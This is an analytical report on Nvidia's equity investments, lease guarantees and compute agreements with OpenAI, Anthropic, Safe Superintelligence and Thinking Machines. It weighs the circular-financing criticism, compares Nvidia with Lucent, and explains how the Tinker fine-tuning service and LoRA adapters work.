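Unusually, the companies specified that the campus's planned eight gigawatts, which they call "IT-gigawatts", cover only the computing equipment. At least ten gigawatts of new power generation are to supply the campus, about 1.25 times what its computers use. That ratio is within the range that Epoch AI assumes for cooling and other loads. Nvidia is supporting the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts and has an option on the other 3.75.

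Nvidia's shares fell 5% after the Wall Street Journal reported in July that the proposed guarantee was $250 billion. By 14 August the figure was below $120 billion, mainly because Nvidia had halved the capacity it would initially cover. However, Dina (2026), in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes*, attributes the reduction to the fall in the share price. The Journal reported that Nvidia also wanted to address investors' concerns about risk. Nvidia signed on 17 August with a limit of $105 billion.

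Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell the site. Nvidia then covers any shortfall, up to its limit. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a building's value at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, though an insolvent OpenAI might not be able to.

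In *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, Dina (2026) concludes from Nvidia's regulatory filing that Nvidia is backing the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. But Nvidia says its support covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" and includes a commitment on the site's residual value, so it seems to cover at least some of the rent. The guarantee takes effect in phases as data centres open between 2028 and 2030, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent.

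Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia would have paid OpenAI each time another gigawatt started running. The guarantee requires no payment if all goes well, but Nvidia could owe a large sum when OpenAI is in trouble and demand for Nvidia's chips may also be weak.

Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy itself and would help arrange the separate $350 billion financing for the campus's chips. The companies have not said who will own the chips. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to continue through 2032.

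### Anthropic and the role of Microsoft

Anthropic develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. On 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an agreement under which Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in the company and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and "contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt".

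It is unclear whether the $30 billion includes the gigawatt. The word "additional" suggests that the gigawatt comes on top of the $30 billion. But further down, Anthropic describes its commitment as "initially" up to one gigawatt of Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, which could mean that the $30 billion pays for some or all of it. If a gigawatt costs about $9.7 billion a year to own and power, as in the earlier example, $30 billion would cover roughly three years, excluding any profit for Microsoft, so either reading is possible.

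Thinking Machines agreed to take at least one gigawatt, while Anthropic, already a much larger company, agreed to take at most one gigawatt at first.

Microsoft is the cloud provider between Anthropic and Nvidia. It can buy the machines from Nvidia or rent them from another data-centre company, then charge Anthropic for using them over several years. It is well placed to carry the risk that Anthropic will stop paying, because many other Azure customers could use the same GPUs.

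In return, Microsoft got rent and access to Claude for customers of Foundry, its service for building AI applications. It also kept Claude in its Copilot products and, as an investor, stands to gain if Anthropic's shares rise.

Amazon, which designs its own AI chips, remained Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner after the agreement. Anthropic probably wanted much of the Azure capacity to serve Claude to users, since the announcement was largely about making Claude available to Microsoft's customers. The agreement gave Nvidia a way to win more business from a lab that relied heavily on its competitors. Nvidia and Anthropic called it their first deep technology partnership, and agreed to adapt Claude to Nvidia's hardware and future Nvidia hardware to Claude.

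Nvidia's payment to Anthropic is less well documented than its payment to OpenAI. Nvidia listed the investment among its highlights in February 2026 but gave no amount. In March, Reuters reported that Nvidia had invested $10 billion, which would be the full sum. The companies have not said whether either investor had to wait for Anthropic to use a certain amount of capacity before paying.

Huang said in March that this investment, too, might be Nvidia's last in the company, because Anthropic was preparing to go public. By November Anthropic had filed for a listing and hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, though some of its investors thought that unrealistic. Deutscher reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. That growth makes it a much better credit risk than Thinking Machines, even if the valuation is unrealistic.

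### Safe Superintelligence's tenfold increase

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) resembles Thinking Machines more closely than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross. Gross later left for Meta. SSI plans to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, before it sells anything. By July 2026 it had raised more than $7 billion but had not released any notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

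On 27 July, Nvidia and SSI announced a long-term partnership (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's "substantial investment", together with access to Vera Rubin systems, would let SSI increase its computing "by an order of magnitude". The joint press release includes no deadline, but SSI set a twelve-month target in a post on X, quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI would have to reach that target by late July 2027.

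Outsiders cannot check the tenfold increase because SSI has not disclosed how much computing it had before. The companies also did not disclose the new machines' power, price, site or owner. Ten times as much computing doesn't necessarily require ten times as much power, since newer chips usually do more calculations with the same electricity.

Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that the SSI deal was worth $5 billion. At Kress's rate of $40 billion a gigawatt, that would buy the Nvidia equipment for 125 megawatts, or pay to own and run about 100 megawatts for five years on the earlier assumptions. SSI could afford more than this with whatever remains of the money it had raised before, but it would struggle to pay for a gigawatt. A tenfold increase could transform SSI's research and still be a small fraction of what Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy.

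It is also unclear how much of SSI Nvidia now owns. SSI's last known valuation was $32 billion. If Nvidia invested $5 billion at that pre-money valuation, it bought 13.5%, but SSI may well have asked for a higher one. The timing is slightly uncertain too, because the press release describes the investment as already made, whereas SSI wrote on the same day that Nvidia "is making" it. That wording could mean some of the money was still to come.

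Nvidia was already a shareholder in Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Alphabet and Nvidia had both backed the lab. At the time, SSI relied mainly on Google's TPUs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Nvidia's second investment therefore came with a switch by SSI away from a competitor's chips. Thinking Machines was already using Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia had less new business to win there.

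Before investing, Nvidia also got what the companies called "rare access" to SSI's research. That may have reassured Nvidia about a lab with no sales, but nobody outside the two companies can judge what it saw. As of early December, SSI did not appear to have published any update on its computing.

### The four agreements compared

The table puts the three agreements beside the one with Thinking Machines. "Undisclosed" means that the companies have not made the detail public.

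| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date announced | 22 September 2025; new terms on 27 February 2026 | 18 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 10 March 2026 |
| Power | At least 10 GW in the letter of intent; 5 GW in February 2026; about 12 GW in total by August | Up to 1 GW at first | Undisclosed | At least 1 GW |
| Cooling and other site loads | Excluded for the Ohio campus; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
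| Nvidia equity announced | Up to $100 billion | Up to $10 billion | "Substantial" | "Significant" |
| Nvidia equity confirmed | $30 billion | Undisclosed; $10 billion reported | Undisclosed; $5 billion reported | Undisclosed |
| Owner of the hardware | Undisclosed for new machines; cloud companies run many existing ones | Undisclosed; probably Microsoft or its suppliers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
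| Payment tied to deployment | Yes in the letter of intent; undisclosed for the $30 billion | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but Nvidia invested before deployment |
| Status in December 2026 | Investment finalised; Ohio lease signed, with first capacity due in 2028 | Claude available on Azure; amount of Nvidia capacity in use undisclosed | Investment announced; progress on computing undisclosed | Investment made; first machines due in early 2027 |

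Much of the Thinking Machines agreement is standard for Nvidia. All four labs took Nvidia's money, plan to use Vera Rubin and agreed to work with its engineers. The two small labs, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, already had Nvidia as a shareholder, and neither disclosed the size of the investment or named a site or an owner for the machines. The vagueness of the March announcement is therefore not a sign of a problem specific to Thinking Machines.

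It is much less common for a lab of that size to promise a full gigawatt. Anthropic named a similar amount, but it had Microsoft to provide the machines and large revenues to pay for renting them. OpenAI has several cloud companies and, for the Ohio campus, Nvidia's guarantee. SSI announced no amount of power, so it can meet its target with whatever it can afford. Thinking Machines committed to a one-gigawatt minimum without announcing a host or any credit support.

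Nvidia also probably invested less per gigawatt in Thinking Machines, at least at first. The plan for OpenAI and the agreement with Anthropic both come to up to $10 billion a gigawatt. OpenAI's $30 billion comes to $6 billion for each of the five gigawatts announced with it, or $2.5 billion if spread over all 12. If Nvidia had invested $6 billion in Thinking Machines in March, that would have been three times everything the company had raised before. An investment that large seems unlikely, because the company went back to investors for $5 billion to $6 billion only six months later. The $2.5 billion to $3 billion that Nvidia is reportedly considering would bring its total to at least the lower OpenAI figure of $2.5 billion a gigawatt.

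The agreements also differ in their engineering work. Nvidia agreed to coordinate its product plans with OpenAI's and to adapt future hardware to Anthropic's needs, and SSI is to help develop Nvidia's future computing platforms. With Thinking Machines, Nvidia announced only an effort to design systems for Nvidia architectures, so the lab may have less influence over the chips. However, the Thinking Machines agreement is the only one of the four that mentions open models.

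The timing of Nvidia's payments matters most for judging how firm the Thinking Machines deal is. OpenAI was to get Nvidia's money only as it installed machines, and the unpaid part was easy to drop when the companies changed their plans. Thinking Machines has apparently received its money already, so its one-gigawatt commitment is the part that could still shrink. The unpublished contract may give Nvidia some protection, such as a right to withhold later investments if the lab buys less, but neither company has said so.

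## The dispute over circular financing

Critics call it circular financing when Nvidia invests in a lab that buys its machines, because some of Nvidia's money returns to it as sales. For Thinking Machines, that money could pay for only a small part of a full gigawatt, so the amount that other investors and lenders would put in only because Nvidia had invested matters more. Nvidia answered its critics in November 2025. Its main figures were right at the time, but they are now out of date because Nvidia has since invested and guaranteed much more.

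### A $3 billion investment and $40 billion of sales

Suppose Nvidia pays $3 billion for new shares in Thinking Machines, the top of the range Dina reported in September, and the lab then spends $10 billion a year on Nvidia equipment for four years. By Nvidia's estimate, that $40 billion would buy the equipment for one gigawatt.

- Nvidia's share of the money: $3 billion ÷ $40 billion = 7.5%
- Money the lab has to find elsewhere: $37 billion
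- Nvidia's share in the first year, if the lab spends the whole investment on machines: $3 billion ÷ $10 billion = 30%

The 7.5% is a maximum, because the lab would also spend some of the $3 billion on salaries and other costs. But it applies only if Thinking Machines completes the gigawatt, and the sales would be more circular if the project went badly. If the lab installed a tenth of the gigawatt and then ran out of money, it would have bought only $4 billion of equipment, and Nvidia could have supplied up to 75% of the cash.

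An investment like this can be cheap for Nvidia if it has machines to spare. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to make its products, so $3 billion of machines costs it roughly $750 million. If the whole investment came back as sales, Nvidia would have $3 billion of shares and $3 billion of extra revenue for that $750 million in production costs. No purely financial investor could get the shares so cheaply. But while Nvidia is selling everything it can make, each machine that goes to Thinking Machines is one that another customer would have bought, so the shares cost Nvidia the full $3 billion.

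The 7.5% also leaves out guarantees, because a guarantor pays nothing unless the customer defaults. At the rate Nvidia accepted for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, guaranteeing the lease on a gigawatt would add about $25 billion to Nvidia's maximum loss, bringing it to $28 billion, or 70% of the sales. The expected cost would be much lower. For example, it would be $1.25 billion if there were a one-in-ten chance of a default that cost Nvidia half the guaranteed amount. But without the guarantee, the landlord might refuse to build, and Thinking Machines would have nowhere to put the machines.

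An investment can have a similar effect without a guarantee if it reassures lenders. Suppose banks lend $20 billion that they would have refused to lend without Nvidia's $3 billion. Nvidia has still supplied only 7.5% of the money, but $23 billion of its sales depend on its investment.

| Assumption | Nvidia's cash | Most it could lose | Sales that depend on Nvidia's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other investors would have supplied the $3 billion anyway | $3 billion | $3 billion | None |
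| Nobody else would have supplied it, but lenders are unaffected | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion (7.5%) |
| The investment also brings in $20 billion of loans | $3 billion | $3 billion | $23 billion (58%) |
| Nvidia also guarantees a lease that the landlord would otherwise refuse | $3 billion | $28 billion | $40 billion (100%) |

It is unclear which row best describes Thinking Machines. Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round and Accel is reportedly leading the new one, so some investors are willing to invest on their own judgement. But the lab failed to raise about $5 billion in late 2025, and Nvidia is reportedly supplying half of a round of similar size a year later, so some of the new money may well depend on Nvidia. The last row is hypothetical because Nvidia has not announced a guarantee for the lab.

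Nvidia wants to bring in lenders for its customers in general. The plan for Apollo, BlackRock and other firms to raise more than $500 billion rests on memorandums of understanding, and Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that these may not lead to final agreements. The firms are to assess the loans independently, but Nvidia may promise to cover part of the loss if a project's equipment or buildings prove to be worth less than expected.

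### Nvidia's total exposure

Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026 gives the fullest account of how much the company has invested in and promised to its customers and partners.

| Form of support | Amount | What Nvidia could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it owns in other companies | $99 billion | The value of the shares |
| Shares it has committed to buy | $25 billion | The value of the shares, once it has bought them |
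| Guarantees of leases and power payments | $108.5 billion | Payments the tenants fail to make, up to this limit |
| Promises to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion | Rent for capacity that no other customer wants |
| Data-centre leases it plans to pass on to others | $20 billion | Rent until someone else takes over the lease |

The total is about $289 billion, nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue over the preceding year, though it is not a forecast of losses. Nvidia signed $105 billion of the guarantees in August, for Ohio buildings that do not exist yet, and $48 billion of the shares are in public companies. Nvidia also owns shares in some suppliers and partners that buy few of its chips.

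According to Osmonbekov, Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said in November that guarantees had reached $118 billion and commitments to neoclouds had fallen to $32 billion.

Losing Thinking Machines as a customer would not have much effect on Nvidia's results. If the lab bought $10 billion of equipment a year, that would bring Nvidia $2.5 billion in revenue a quarter, which is 2.2% of the $115.8 billion Nvidia took in during the quarter to 25 October.

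Nvidia depends much more on a few large customers. In the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue. In July, five customers owed 70% of what Nvidia had billed but not yet collected. These figures don't show who uses the chips, because direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies. But Nvidia estimates that one "AI research and deployment company," which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing capacity from Nvidia's customers.

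### Whether Nvidia is creating its own demand

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the broadest criticism. He wrote on X in November 2025 that true end demand was "ridiculously small" and that almost all customers were funded by their dealers. A year later, James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, was more cautious, telling Osmonbekov that someone "really cynical" could say Nvidia was generating its own demand.

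Nvidia replied to Burry and other critics in a memo to stock analysts later that month. It said that its investments equalled about 7% of revenue in the latest quarter and 3% over nine months. It added that the companies it backed got most of their money from other investors and most of their revenue from other customers, and it denied relying on vendor financing. Kress had said on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), shortly before the memo, that cloud companies had sold out their capacity and that even Nvidia's older GPUs were fully in use.

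Nvidia's figures were accurate. It spent $4.95 billion on shares in the first nine months of that fiscal year, when its revenue was about $148 billion. But in the same nine months of 2026 it spent $58.1 billion on revenue of about $294 billion, so its share purchases rose from 3% of revenue to 20%. The investment in OpenAI accounts for much of the increase. In the latest quarter alone, share purchases were about 14% of revenue, still twice the level Nvidia cited in its defence.

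Even 20% is far below "almost all", and it is an upper limit, because some of the money went to companies that are not significant customers and labs do not spend everything they raise on chips at once. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the latest quarter, $60.1 billion out of $107.6 billion (secwatch.observer). Most of these companies can pay from their own profits.

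But the hyperscalers rent many of those machines to labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have raised money from Nvidia. Sales to Nvidia's other data-centre customers, including neoclouds, businesses and governments, are also growing faster than sales to hyperscalers. They rose by 195% in a year, from about 31% of data-centre revenue to 44%. Many neoclouds have to borrow to buy GPUs, so Nvidia's growth now depends more on whether its customers can raise money.

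Nvidia is also a customer of some of the companies that buy its chips. In July it had committed $29 billion to renting cloud services for its own research, including work on open models and self-driving cars. This is separate from the $36 billion it had promised to pay AI cloud companies for capacity if they can't find other customers. A cloud company that buys GPUs because of such a promise has placed a real order, but nobody yet knows whether anyone other than Nvidia wants to use them. These promises had fallen to $32 billion by October, which is a mildly good sign because they shrink as other customers take the capacity, although they also shrink when Nvidia uses it.

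Burry's criticism fits some labs better than others. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in revenue is difficult to explain without real demand for its models. Thinking Machines has annual revenue of slightly more than $100 million, about 1% of what it would spend on Nvidia equipment each year in the example above, so investors and lenders would have to pay for almost all of that equipment. Dina notes that Safe Superintelligence had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested in July. Nvidia's sales to small labs like these show that investors, including Nvidia itself, expect demand.

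### Valuations and investment gains

Critics also worry that Nvidia and the labs raise each other's valuations. Nvidia's investment helps a lab sell shares at a higher price, and the lab's orders help raise Nvidia's share price. Nvidia can then record a gain on its stake and has more reason to invest again. Kisner describes part of this when he says that Nvidia has "all kinds of incentives" to "fuel the fire" and that the markets reward it for doing so.

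At the time of Nvidia's November 2025 reply, Huang defended the investments to analysts, saying that they would widen the use of Nvidia's software and that he expected the stake in OpenAI to bring extraordinary returns. Nvidia also separates investment gains from sales in its accounts, so readers can see what it earned from selling chips. It reports the gains below operating income and publishes an adjusted profit that excludes most of them. In the quarter to July, net income was $59.7 billion and the adjusted figure was $54 billion.

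This answers the accounting complaint but does not address how the labs' valuations are set. Investors may take the price Nvidia pays for a lab's shares as evidence of what the lab is worth. But Nvidia also expects to profit from selling the lab machines, so a lab worth $30 billion to an ordinary investor could be worth more to Nvidia. For Thinking Machines, Accel's reported role as lead investor reduces this problem but does not remove it.

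Recent results suggest that the effect is weaker than critics fear. In the quarter to October, Nvidia's net gains on shares fell to $1.8 billion, including a $1 billion loss on private holdings, even though it kept investing. Its market value had dropped from more than $5 trillion in 2025 to $3.7 trillion by 18 November 2026, while its revenue doubled. If investments and orders reliably pushed up the valuations of all the companies involved, neither Nvidia's gains nor its market value should have fallen.

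### Losses that would arrive together

Kisner's main criticism is that Nvidia is "double exposed". If spending on AI falls, Nvidia will sell fewer chips and its shares in AI companies will lose value at the same time. An ordinary supplier would lose only sales, and an investor with a diversified portfolio would lose much less from the fall in AI shares.

Nvidia largely concedes this in its filing, warning that customers may run out of money or become insolvent, that it may have to pay for cloud capacity it cannot use or resell, and that it may not be able to reduce its commitments if demand falls short. But it says it chooses customers carefully. Kress said in November that it took "a lot of work" to decide which customers' data centres to support, and that Nvidia examined each company's strength and plans. Neoclouds have also put $712 million into escrow to cover part of what Nvidia might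 owe on their leases.

Careful selection protects Nvidia from the failure of one badly run lab, but not from a fall in demand across the industry. The Ohio guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating, so Nvidia will keep backing OpenAI until lenders consider it safe.

To see roughly which losses would be largest, suppose demand for AI computing halves and Nvidia's shares in other companies lose half their value.

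- Sales would fall by $58 billion a quarter, which would cost Nvidia about $43 billion in gross profit.
- The shares it owned in July would lose about $50 billion, once.
- If nobody else rented the capacity it has promised to pay for, it would owe neoclouds about $5 billion a year.
- It would owe nothing on the Ohio guarantees at first, because the first building is not due until 2028.

Within two quarters, the lost sales would cost Nvidia more than everything else on this list combined. It would face that loss even if it had never invested in a customer.

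Nvidia has also made commitments to its own suppliers, mostly for memory and manufacturing capacity. These rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. They are the largest part of the $540 billion in total commitments that Shilov reports, and the guarantees and promises to neoclouds make up the rest. Nvidia can cancel or postpone some of the supply orders before they become firm, but in a slump it might still have to pay for parts it could not sell.

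### Lucent's loans to its customers

Jim Chanos, an investor who bet against the energy company Enron before it collapsed, has compared Nvidia to Lucent Technologies, which made telephone and internet equipment. Nvidia rejected the comparison in its November 2025 memo. After a 1996 American law opened local telephone markets to competition, dozens of young companies with little money set out to build networks. Lucent lent to many of them so they could buy its equipment.

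By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, or 24% of that year's revenue of about $33.8 billion. Customers had not yet drawn most of it. WinStar, which used rooftop antennas to connect offices to the internet, was one of the largest borrowers. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend it up to $2 billion. WinStar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to advance more money. A court later found that Lucent had pressed WinStar to buy equipment long before WinStar needed it, so that Lucent could report the sales earlier. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million plus interest.

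Many other young telephone companies also failed. Lucent set aside roughly $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 fiscal years, equal to about an eighth of its net losses of about $28 billion over the two years. Most of the losses came from the collapse in sales and from writing down assets that Lucent had bought or built expecting growth. Its revenue fell to about $21 billion in 2001 and $12 billion in 2002. Lucent cut most of its staff and, in 2006, merged with its French rival Alcatel.

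| | Lucent, 2000 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main forms of support | Loans and guarantees | Shares, guarantees and promises to rent capacity |
| Support other than shares, as a share of a year's revenue | 24% | 41% |
| The same, without the Ohio campus | 24% | 12% |
| Cash from operations | Very little | $74.4 billion in six months |
| Customers' capacity | Much of it idle | Nvidia says it is fully in use |

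Nvidia most resembles Lucent in its choice of customers. Both companies supported young businesses that had large plans and could not borrow enough on their own. The percentages for Nvidia compare its guarantees and neocloud commitments in October with its revenue over the preceding year. Relative to revenue, Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did, though almost entirely because of one campus for one customer.

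Nvidia bought shares in Thinking Machines, which the lab never has to repay, so the investment cannot push it into bankruptcy as a loan could. Nvidia takes more risk than a lender would. If the lab failed, Nvidia would be among the last to get anything back, whereas WinStar's lenders had a claim on its assets. Nvidia's guarantees are much closer to Lucent's loans to its customers, and they have grown from $3.5 billion at the start of 2026 to $118 billion.

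Nvidia is far richer than Lucent was. Lucent reported large profits in the late 1990s but collected little cash from its operations. Nvidia collected $74.4 billion from its operations in six months and could lose its entire investment in Thinking Machines without difficulty. But in the same six months it spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares and $45.3 billion on share buybacks and dividends, which together exceeded the cash from its operations. It also borrowed $25 billion in June. It could stop the buybacks if it needed the money.

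Nvidia is also waiting longer to be paid. In the 2025 memo, it cited its customers' average payment time of 53 days as evidence that it was not lending to them. Unpaid bills then rose from about 51 days' worth of sales in January 2026 to about 60 in July. Nvidia attributes this to longer terms for some investment-grade customers, who can have up to a year to pay. These customers are much safer borrowers than WinStar, but such terms are a form of vendor financing.

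The strongest point in Nvidia's favour is that its machines are in use. In the telecoms boom, companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and most of it still carried no traffic after the crash. Nvidia, by contrast, still cannot make enough GPUs to fill its orders. But shortages can end quickly. Lucent's customers also ordered heavily until 2000, and some could pay only while investors kept funding them. With $390 billion of supply on order, Nvidia is betting that the shortage of AI computing capacity will last.

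### Studies by central banks and the IMF

Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have mostly studied the wider AI boom rather than individual deals. In December 2025 the Bank of England used industry forecasts to estimate that companies could spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years. It expected about half of this to come from outside finance, mainly debt. It also warned that AI companies were becoming more closely tied to one another and to lenders, so a fall in share prices could lead to losses on loans.

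Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, studied company accounts and data on private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. They reported in January 2026 that private credit to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. They concluded that companies were starting to fund the AI boom with debt as well as their own cash.

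The IMF modeled what would happen if AI disappointed investors. In its scenario, published the same month, a moderate fall in AI companies' share prices, together with tighter credit, reduced global growth by 0.4 percentage points, which would be a noticeable slowdown but not a global recession.

All three studies support the claim that losses would arrive together, because they describe ways trouble could spread from AI companies to lenders or the wider economy. They are less useful for judging Nvidia's deals, since none estimates how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from its own investments or how much lending would disappear if it stopped investing. They also appeared before Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees, which tie it more closely to a customer's debts than anything it had done before.

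### Access to scarce chips

A supplier that owns part of one customer has a reason to treat that customer's rivals worse. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a competition law specialist at Vanderbilt University, raised this concern after Nvidia announced its plan to invest in OpenAI in September 2025. She argued that each company would profit from the other's success, so Nvidia might refuse to sell chips to OpenAI's competitors or offer them worse terms. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company would make every customer a top priority, "with or without any equity stake".

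The public evidence doesn't settle whether Nvidia favours companies it has invested in, because Nvidia does not publish how it divides its supply. The first cloud companies to receive Vera Rubin racks included CoreWeave and Nebius, in which Nvidia owns shares, but also Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which buy so much that they would expect early deliveries anyway. Safe Superintelligence got access to Vera Rubin through the same partnership that included Nvidia's investment, which shows that Nvidia negotiates chips and money together, but not that another lab had to wait longer as a result. Nvidia has also invested in so many competing labs that favouring one would often hurt another of its investments, though a young lab without Nvidia's money has more reason to worry.

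The evidence is firmer that Nvidia uses its support to keep out rival chipmakers. In exchange for Nvidia's guarantees, the Ohio campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware throughout OpenAI's 20-year leases, with limited exceptions. AMD and Google will find it very hard to sell chips for one of the largest planned sites in the world, even if their chips become better or cheaper. Nvidia has not announced any such condition for Thinking Machines.

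In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of similar partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs, based on documents the agency had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide. They found that some labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. They warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers and for competitors to get computing capacity, but did not conclude that the deals were illegal. The study did not cover Nvidia's investments.

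In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority expressed concern about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Nvidia disclosed in its February 2025 annual report that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea had asked about its GPU sales, how it allocated supply, and its investments in companies that develop AI models, the same issues that Allensworth raised.

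Such requests do not mean that a regulator has found wrongdoing. Nvidia's July 2026 filing lists no competition case over its investments under legal proceedings, though it mentions unnamed government inquiries. A small stake in a lab that its founder controls would also be hard to challenge as a merger. A regulator would have a stronger case if it could show that Nvidia delayed or refused deliveries to labs that bought other companies' chips, which would require Nvidia's internal records.

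## Tinker, the service for customising models

Thinking Machines earns most of its money from Tinker, a service for fine-tuning AI models. The customer writes a program that controls the training, and Thinking Machines runs the GPUs that carry it out. Tinker can make a model much better at a narrow task if the customer has good private data. But customers can also fine-tune models elsewhere, and Tinker's reported revenue would pay for only a small part of a gigawatt of computing capacity.

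Thinking Machines Lab announced Tinker on 1 October 2025 as a private test version that was free at first, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Unveils ‘Tinker’ to Cut AI Training Costs* reports that early testers from Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and the AI safety group Redwood Research used it for experiments in mathematics, chemistry and reinforcement learning. The company announced in its 12 December 2025 post *Tinker* that it had dropped the waiting list and added models that accept images.

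### How a fine-tuning job works

Tinker lets customers choose the training method, whereas many older fine-tuning services ask customers to upload their data and then choose the method for them. According to VentureBeat, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that Tinker users keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the infrastructure trouble. These figures are his impression rather than measurements.

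Suppose an insurer has 5,000 customer letters of about 1,000 tokens each, and its staff have marked which department should handle each one. It wants a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to learn to sort them. The insurer writes a short Python program that runs on an ordinary computer and calls the operations in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*:

1. `forward_backward` sends a batch of, say, 64 letters with the correct answers. Tinker's GPUs run the model, measure its error and calculate the gradient, the direction in which each trainable number should move.
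2. `optim_step` moves the numbers slightly in that direction. The program repeats these two calls for about 234 batches, which takes it through all the letters three times.
3. `sample` makes the model write answers. The insurer uses it to test the model on letters that were not in the training data.
4. A save function stores the result, which the insurer can download and run somewhere else.

The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 1.61 if that probability is 20%, and 0.11 if it is 90%. Customers can also write their own measure, but Tinker then has to run the model forward an extra time.

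In reinforcement learning, the customer's program first calls `sample`, which has the model write several answers. The program scores them, and `forward_backward` calculates how to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Thinking Machines divides the work among its GPUs and recovers from hardware failures. The customer can try a different model by changing one line of the program.

### The mathematics of LoRA

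Tinker does not change the original model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Take a weight matrix W with n rows and n columns. LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns, where r, called the rank, is much smaller than n. Training changes only A and B, which together form an adapter. In practice, programmers multiply BA by a constant that controls how strongly the adapter affects the model. B starts as all zeros, so the customised model initially behaves exactly like the original.

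Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has square matrices with 4,096 rows. At rank 32, Tinker's default, the count for one of them is:

- Frozen numbers in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million
- Trained numbers in B: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072
- Trained numbers in A: 32 × 4,096 = 131,072
- Total trained: 262,144, or 1.6% of W

Across the whole model, a rank-32 adapter has about 88 million numbers, roughly 1% of the model's 8 billion.

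This saving limits the kinds of change the adapter can make. Matrix A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 32, and B expands those 32 back to 4,096, so whatever the adapter learns about that layer has to pass through those 32 numbers. That is usually enough for sorting letters, but not for learning a new language from scratch.

LoRA also needs less arithmetic. Ordinary training takes six operations per parameter per token, two of which calculate how each weight should change. LoRA skips those two for frozen weights, so it takes slightly more than four. For the matrix above, that is 68% of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning.

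### One base model for many customers

The larger saving comes from sharing the base model among customers. For an input x, the customised layer calculates Wx + B(Ax). W is the same for every customer who uses that base model, so the GPUs can calculate Wx for many customers' tokens together and then add each customer's small correction, B(Ax).

A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. A hundred customers with separate copies would need 1,600 gigabytes of GPU memory. If they shared one copy and each had a rank-32 adapter of about 0.18 gigabytes, they would need 16 gigabytes for the model and 18 for the adapters. This reduction in memory matters more for large models. Inkling, the company's open-weights model, has 975 billion parameters, so a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack could hold only about ten full copies at 16 bits.

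Full fine-tuning needs still more memory, because the system must store a gradient and some running averages for every weight. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model. LoRA training takes only slightly more than running the model.

Sharing also keeps the GPUs busy. A researcher who rents a GPU pays for it even while fixing a bug or deciding what to try next. Tinker charges by the token, so Thinking Machines bears the cost of idle time, but it can fill the gaps in one customer's work with another's. The arrangement works best when many customers choose the same few models, because the whole base model takes up GPU memory even when only one customer is paying to use it.

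### Tests of LoRA

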